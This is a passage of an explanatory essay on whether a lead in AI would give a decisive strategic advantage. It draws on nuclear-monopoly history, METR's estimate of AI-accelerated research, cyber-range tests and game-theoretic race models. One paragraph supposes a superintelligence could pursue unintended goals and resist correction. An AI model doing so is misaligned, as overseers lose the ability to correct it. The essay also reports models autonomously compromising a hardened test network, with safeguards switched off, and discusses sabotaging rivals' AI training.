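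Powell's condition suggests another reason the United States didn't attack: losing its monopoly did not make it much weaker at once. In June 1950 it had nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could deliver them, while the Soviet Union had only a handful of bombs. The American advantage shrank over many years, and a war would have been extremely destructive. The theory predicts peace when the shift in power is small and slow and a war would be very destructive.

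Later American leads were no more decisive. The Soviet Union eventually matched the hydrogen bomb, smaller warheads, longer ranges and better accuracy (Norris, 2013, *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*).

### What the side in front can offer

A side that expects to take the lead can try to make its rival less afraid, for example by sharing the source of its strength. Fearon notes that a rising state may have reason to give away some of its new power, and that European states once expected a country that gained territory to let its rivals gain some too. If Anna shares enough of her planner to keep Ben's chance of winning at 25%, she averages $1.6 billion. That is more than the $1.4 billion she gets from a war, but well below the $2.4 billion, before costs, that she could make if he never noticed the planner.

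Sharing too much is also risky, because the rival may use what it gets to demand more. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, partly because it expected further demands, and the two countries went to war. In September 1945 Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, proposed approaching the Soviet Union directly about controlling the bomb and cooperating on atomic energy. Truman's cabinet was divided, and the proposal failed.

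Inspection addresses the problem that Debs and Monteiro describe, since a rival who can see that there is no secret project has no reason to strike on suspicion. But inspectors also see other things. In June 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would control all dangerous atomic work and inspect every country, with punishments that no government could veto. The Americans would give up their own bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted them to destroy the bombs first. Soviet leaders were unwilling to open their country to inspectors while the American monopoly lasted, and the Americans were unwilling to disarm before they could check anything.

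The leading side could instead bind itself to reassure the rival, whereas a driver in Chicken throws away the steering wheel to frighten the other driver. Anna would need to guarantee Ben $400 million from the last two years, instead of the $100 million he could otherwise expect. She might put the money where she can't reach it, or give a third country the means to enforce the deal. But she couldn't then change the arrangement if Ben cheated or a new enemy appeared, and few third parties are strong enough to restrain the leading power. Civilian custody of the American bombs shows how limited such measures can be. It restrained the generals and left the air force less prepared, but it gave the Soviet Union no guarantee, because the president could hand the bombs to the military whenever he wanted.

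Secrecy requires no agreement, and it may protect a project until it is too late for the rival to attack. But it also gives the rival reason to be suspicious and keeps useful information from people on the leader's own side. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) describes Groves working to restore the ability to use atomic weapons a year before the president learned how weak the country was. In a 1949 speech quoted in Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that governed atomic energy, complained that only a few officials knew whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred.

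Scientists doubted from the start that secrecy would work for long. *Security Classification of Information* quotes a committee that advised Groves and did not believe that concealing scientific information could contribute to national security in the long term. The first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki, based on a design that spies had supplied.

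## Would a lead in AI be decisive?

The United States had the atomic bomb to itself for four years and never turned it into a decisive advantage. Many people expect a lead in AI to bring a far greater advantage. They have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the most competent people at every kind of mental work, and superintelligence, which would far surpass them. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom called what such a lead might bring a "decisive strategic advantage". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes his definition, under which the holder could achieve "complete world domination". The best-known recent case for expecting such an advantage is *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner.

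Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this view the dominance doctrine. It needs four claims to be true:

1. A short lead grows into a large gap in ability.
2. Greater ability gives the leader power over a state that has prepared to defend itself.
3. The leader can use that power before its rivals catch up.
4. The rivals don't stop the leader first.

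Someone who gave each claim a 70% chance and treated them as independent would have only 24% confidence in the conclusion. But the claims aren't independent, because a large enough gap in ability would also make a rival easier to overpower and give it less time to respond.

### From a short lead to a large gap

Aschenbrenner starts from the fact that AI systems can help build better AI systems. If they came to do nearly all of that work, the pace of human researchers would no longer limit progress, and each improvement would speed up the next. A lead of a few months could then be the difference between a system about as able as people and one far beyond them. Amadori and colleagues quote a presentation to investors in which Anthropic similarly predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch.

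The best evidence on how far this process has gone is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* puts the rate based on benchmark scores at 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true speed-up could be from 1.3 to 3 times and attributed roughly 80% of it to the use of AI; faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

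People still ran the research, mostly using AI as an assistant. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, a researcher who works 12 times as fast may still have to wait for computing time or a colleague's results.

The doubling may not extend to every kind of work. The benchmark scores cover tasks with answers that are easy to check, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. METR, however, saw nothing that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that judgement.

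Suppose Anna's AI company is six months ahead of Ben's when help from AI doubles her pace of progress. If Ben never gets the same help, her lead grows every year by as much progress as she used to make in a year. If his pace doubles when his models reach the level hers had reached when her pace doubled, he stays six months behind, but she now makes twice as much progress in six months. Even if the pace kept rising in this way, he would reach each level of ability six months after she did.

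So the feedback makes Anna's lead more valuable without making it last longer. To lengthen it, she also has to keep Ben from learning how she speeds up her research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said publishing it would risk giving others a road map for going faster. The company evidently thinks its rivals could copy at least some of what it does.

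Rivals have stayed fairly close so far. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 2024 and 2025 showing that open-weight models, which anyone can download, have often matched the best private ones within a year. In December 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the best private ones. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that no lead in AI lasts, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems had shrunk from 9% to 2% in 13 months. These comparisons leave out unreleased models. Such models were behind much of Anthropic's speed-up, so its real lead may be longer than its public products suggest.

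### Gaps that close and gaps that keep growing

A gap of 2% can also mean very different things depending on the measure. Fogelson and colleagues compare a leader who spends exponentially more on computing power with a follower on a fixed budget. Both benefit from cheaper hardware and better methods. If we count those improvements as extra compute, the follower's compute grows exponentially too, only more slowly. Suppose both start with C₀. After t years the leader has b^t × C₀ and the follower a^t × C₀, where b is greater than a and both are greater than 1. If P(C) is the performance that compute C buys, the gap between them is

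P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀).

Fogelson and colleagues prove that this gap eventually shrinks to zero if more compute never lowers performance and performance has a maximum, as a test score does. Both sides approach the same maximum, and the leader gets there sooner. If performance has no maximum, the gap closes only if performance P grows more slowly than log log C, where C is compute, apart from some irregular cases. That growth is extremely slow, since log log C rises by the same amount each time compute is squared.

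Two systems can converge on one measure and diverge on another. Suppose both start with a 10% chance of failing at each step of a task, and the task succeeds only if every step does. The leader's failure rate halves every year and the follower's every two years.

| Year | Leader's success rate per step | Follower's success rate per step | Steps in a task the leader completes half the time | Steps in a task the follower completes half the time |
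|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 97.5% | 95% | 27 | 14 |
| 4 | 99.4% | 97.5% | 111 | 27 |
| 8 | 99.96% | 99.4% | 1,774 | 111 |

The gap in success rates peaks at 2.5 percentage points in year 2 and falls to 0.6 points by year 8. By then the leader can handle tasks 16 times as long, and that ratio is still growing.

Which measure matters depends on what people use the system for. Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so someone who only wants to beat people gains nothing from a better engine. But when two engines play each other, a small difference may decide who wins. Fogelson and colleagues point out that in a winner-takes-all contest, the leader can keep getting the reward even as the performance gap shrinks towards zero. Cyberattacks involve both measures. A follower that can reliably exploit a particular flaw has caught up in that respect, but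 there is no obvious limit to how many targets a better system could attack or how quickly.

The theorem describes the long run, and a gap that eventually closes usually widens first. A leader who needs only a few months of superiority can ignore what happens years later. The proof also assumes that the follower keeps benefiting from shared progress in hardware and methods. If leaders keep more of their discoveries secret, the follower takes longer to catch up.

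### Power over a state that is ready

Even a side that plans far better than its opponent has to act through weapons, computers or people. Aschenbrenner expects superhuman hacking, billions of drones and much better missile defences, and thinks the resulting advantage would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang compare a country that alone has superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors facing the Aztecs.

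In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), the political scientist Alex Weisiger doubts that a lead in AI would be decisive. Weisiger first argues that armies facing clever opponents learn to be unpredictable, which protects them as tossing a coin protected Ben. Even a perfect intelligence would therefore lose a good share of the time. This is true, but randomizing secures only the value of the game, which may be low for the weaker side. A general staff also has to know its options, and it can't sensibly randomize its defences against a kind of attack that nobody on the staff has imagined.

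Weisiger's second argument is that even the best plan a superb planner can find may be a gamble. Germany conquered France in 1940 by deceiving the Allies about where its main attack would come. If French and British generals had understood sooner, they could have cut off and surrounded the attacking force. The planner's owner could at least turn down bad gambles and wait for a better one, as long as its lead lasted.

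On the battlefield, troops can disperse, hide and give up ground to gain time. Weisiger argues that even the best-planned attack on a well-prepared defence would bring heavy losses. In Ukraine, each side has countered the other's drones with jamming and simple nets. A weapon that works well becomes the enemy's main target, so its owner must keep replacing it, and how fast factories can make replacements limits what the planner can achieve. Weisiger also expects a military AI to have blind spots that a motivated enemy could exploit. Amateurs learned to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, which supports that expectation, although the researchers who found its flaw had their own copy to practise on.

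Nuclear weapons are the strongest reason to doubt that a lead in AI would be decisive. Suppose a planner could find and destroy each of an enemy's 100 hidden warheads with a 99% chance of success, and the attempts were independent. It would destroy all of them only 37% of the time. A single surviving warhead could destroy a city, so hardly any government would take those odds. The odds would be different if one attack could disable all the warheads together, for instance by breaking into the system that sends launch orders. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat attempts to disarm a nuclear power, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them.

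One reply is that people can't judge what a superintelligence could do. Rendall and colleagues suggest that human speculation about it may be like gorillas trying to work out how people might defeat them. That is possible, but it gives no more reason to expect a decisive weapon than a decisive defence. Weisiger adds that military victory doesn't guarantee political control. The United States had more than enough force in Afghanistan and Iraq but couldn't impose the governments it wanted.

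Weisiger thinks hacking is where AI is most likely to outperform people by a wide margin, but expects existing precautions to limit the damage. Cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had strong reasons to try. The most important systems often have an air gap, meaning no network connects them to the outside, and Weisiger knows of no reliable way for an AI to get across one. People have sometimes crossed air gaps, however. The Stuxnet worm reached an Iranian plant that was cut off from the internet, probably on a USB stick.

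Ordinary precautions look weaker after a test that the UK AI Security Institute describes in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026). The institute built a simulated company network, hardened it against attack and left no deliberate way in. Both OpenAI models in the title compromised it without human help in every run they completed, and both did original security research along the way. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

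The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The network also had no active defenders to watch for intruders, cut connections or change passwords. The test therefore shows that hardening a network in advance may not be enough, but it didn't measure how the same models would do against defenders who respond, let alone defenders with a comparable model.

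### Whether the lead lasts long enough

Anthropic has tried using a temporary lead in hacking to strengthen defences. In April 2026 it restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of the model's ability to attack software. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organizations access so that they could secure their own systems first. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI judged that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

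The defenders' head start was short. On 9 June, about two months after restricting access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. In April, Mythos Preview had been the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network. By December, models from its rival OpenAI had beaten the institute's hardest one.

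Meanwhile, most of the flaws stayed open. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) describes the security firm VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public list. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix. Some of the reports were probably recent, so that share should rise.

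A planner can find a flaw by itself, but somebody then has to write a fix, check that it breaks nothing and get users to install it. These steps take time, which kept the defenders from making full use of their head start. The same delays would help an attacker with the same lead, who needs only one unpatched flaw and doesn't have to wait for anyone. In hacking, the attacker may therefore be able to act well before the lead runs out.

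Conquest could take longer than the lead lasts. Aschenbrenner wrote that armies without superintelligence would be hopelessly outclassed "within a matter of years", but the lead he describes might last only months. If a lead lasts six months on average and it takes three years to build and use the new forces, the simple lead-time formula gives a 14% chance that the contest ends before the rival catches up. If a cyberattack could settle the contest in a month, the chance would be 86%. Supporters of the dominance doctrine expect AI to shorten the building time too, by designing and running automated factories. The sceptics whom Rendall and colleagues cite reply that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production.

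The leader might also lose its advantage to theft. Rendall and colleagues mention the view that spies would make any lead short-lived. Stealing a finished model could save a rival years of work, as a stolen atomic bomb design did for the Soviet Union. The thief would still need enough computing power to run the model on a large scale, and would fall behind again if the leader kept improving its version.

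### Stopping the leader first

Rivals who believed that a decisive advantage was coming would have reason to prevent it, just as Ben had reason to attack before Anna's planner arrived. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state making an all-out bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals could start with covert cyberattacks on the training of a new model and, if those failed, bomb data centres. The paper proposes using this threat to keep the peace, since no state would make the bid if every state expected sabotage. It calls the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

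One weakness of the comparison with nuclear deterrence is that everyone can see a nuclear attack, whereas a state would have to detect a bid for superintelligence before it succeeded. Even with 11 weeks of access to internal data, METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up ranged from 1.3 to 3 times. A foreign intelligence service would usually have much less information, so a state might miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one, as in the oilfield example, where most of Ben's attacks on suspicion hit a country that was building nothing.

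David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute responded by listing changes the proposal would need in order to meet the conditions for deterrence. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney replied more bluntly in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Rendall and colleagues also have doubts, partly because cyberattacks might not stop a determined project. Bombing would mean attacking a nuclear power, since the United States and China lead in AI, and the group finds it hard to imagine either country doing so over an activity that looks harmless. Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to act.

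Rendall and colleagues don't think this makes an attack impossible. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. The threat of sabotage could make matters worse by giving the leader a reason to hide its work and hurry. Even sabotage that failed to stop a project might delay it long enough for others to catch up.

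Aschenbrenner hopes that once the United States is clearly going to win, it will offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, and that China will accept because it has no better choice. But an American promise would be hardest to enforce at that point, which is the commitment problem that makes declining powers attack early. The offer would be more convincing if the United States made it sooner and included something it couldn't take back.

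### When racing stops paying

In all these arguments, the winner is the one who gains. To gain, it must control its own AI, and the dominance doctrine assumes it will. Rendall and colleagues think it might not, because a superintelligence could pursue goals its makers never intended and resist correction. Two recent models of an AI race include this danger, but their results differ on when a country should slow down.

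Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organization RAND, have two equal countries choose between careful and accelerated development. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. A careful country has a chance x, less than one half, of beating one that accelerates. Racing is then the best choice whatever the other country does if

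(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c.

The left side is what a country gains by racing against a careful rival, before counting the danger. Abraham and colleagues use only symbols, so this example sets A to 100, B to 20 and x to 30%. A country that races alone then gains 0.2 × 80, or 16. The table shows its average payoff for two levels of danger.

| Cost of the danger (c) | The country's choice | Rival is careful | Rival races |
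|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Careful | 60 | 34 |
| 10 | Race | 66 | 50 |
| 30 | Careful | 60 | 14 |
| 30 | Race | 46 | 30 |

When the danger lowers a country's payoff by 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both race, and each gets 50 instead of the 60 it would get if both were careful. When the danger lowers the payoff by 30, each country wants to race only if the other does. Both racing and both being careful are then equilibria, and the countries need some way to reach the second, which is better for them.

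In this model, racing is always the best response to a rival who races, however great the danger. This follows from the assumption that one country's racing creates the full danger, so a second racer adds none. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the result could change if two racers created more danger than one.

In a repeated version of the game, the race continues over many rounds, with a chance in each that AGI arrives. Development brings other returns in the meantime. Suppose the danger counts as a loss of 10, so that racing gains a country 6 on balance. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, two careful countries can stay careful as long as each earns at least 0.67 more per round that way than it would by racing alone. If the chance is 50%, each needs to earn at least 6 more. Restraint therefore becomes harder to maintain as people come to think AGI is close. It becomes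 easier if each country can see what the other is doing and threaten to race in response.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, reach a more hopeful conclusion with a model of a moratorium on superintelligence. Each country either pauses to make its system completely safe or races, and a racer who wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing if W is 1. A catastrophe costs everyone C. A country that pauses while its rival races still makes the world safer, because it may win anyway, and its system would then be safe.

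The amount by which racing improves a country's odds depends on how uncertain the technology is. At the lower of the two uncertainty levels that Roussel and colleagues plot, a country that races against an equal rival who pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. With W at 1, their formulas give the following thresholds, where the front-runner is a country that would win 90% of the time if both sides made the same choice.

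| | Pauses if the rival pauses, when C is at least | Pauses even if the rival races, when C is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two equal rivals | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Front-runner | Any cost | 1.0 |
| Country that is behind | 3.7 | 16.8 |

Two equally matched countries can sustain a pause if a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If it is more than 8.9 times as bad, each country would pause whatever the other did. If a catastrophe means human extinction, many people would put the ratio far above 8.9. But governments act on what they believe, and a leader who thinks the danger is exaggerated may put it below 1.6.

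A lead makes the front-runner more willing to pause, because it will probably win anyway, and makes the country behind less willing. If C is 2, the front-runner pauses and the other country races to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion. A large lead therefore doesn't guarantee a careful race, even if the leader is careful.

The size of the prize is an input to both models, and it is also what the argument over decisive advantage is about. If the loser of the race could keep 30% of the value of winning, the thresholds for equal rivals would fall from 1.6 to 0.8 and from 8.9 to 5.9. In the RAND example, raising the loser's share from 20 to 60 would cut the gain from racing from 16 to 8, so a danger that causes a loss of 10 would be enough to make restraint possible. A government that accepts Weisiger's view of war therefore has less reason to race than one that accepts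 Aschenbrenner's, even if they agree about how dangerous AI is.

The models are just as sensitive to how much racing helps, which nobody has measured. When Roussel and colleagues double the uncertainty about the technology, racing against an equal who pauses raises the chance of winning to only 68%, and the thresholds for equal rivals fall to 0.8 and 2.2. The 15% chance of catastrophe comes from surveys of researchers whose answers vary widely.

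Companies face a similar choice. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it. METR was studying Anthropic at the time and found it moving about twice as fast as before. A company might well call for a slowdown while speeding up if, like the countries Abraham and colleagues describe, it wanted everyone to slow down but was unwilling to go first. A company that had no intention of slowing down might do the same, and it would be hard to tell the two apart until a rival paused.
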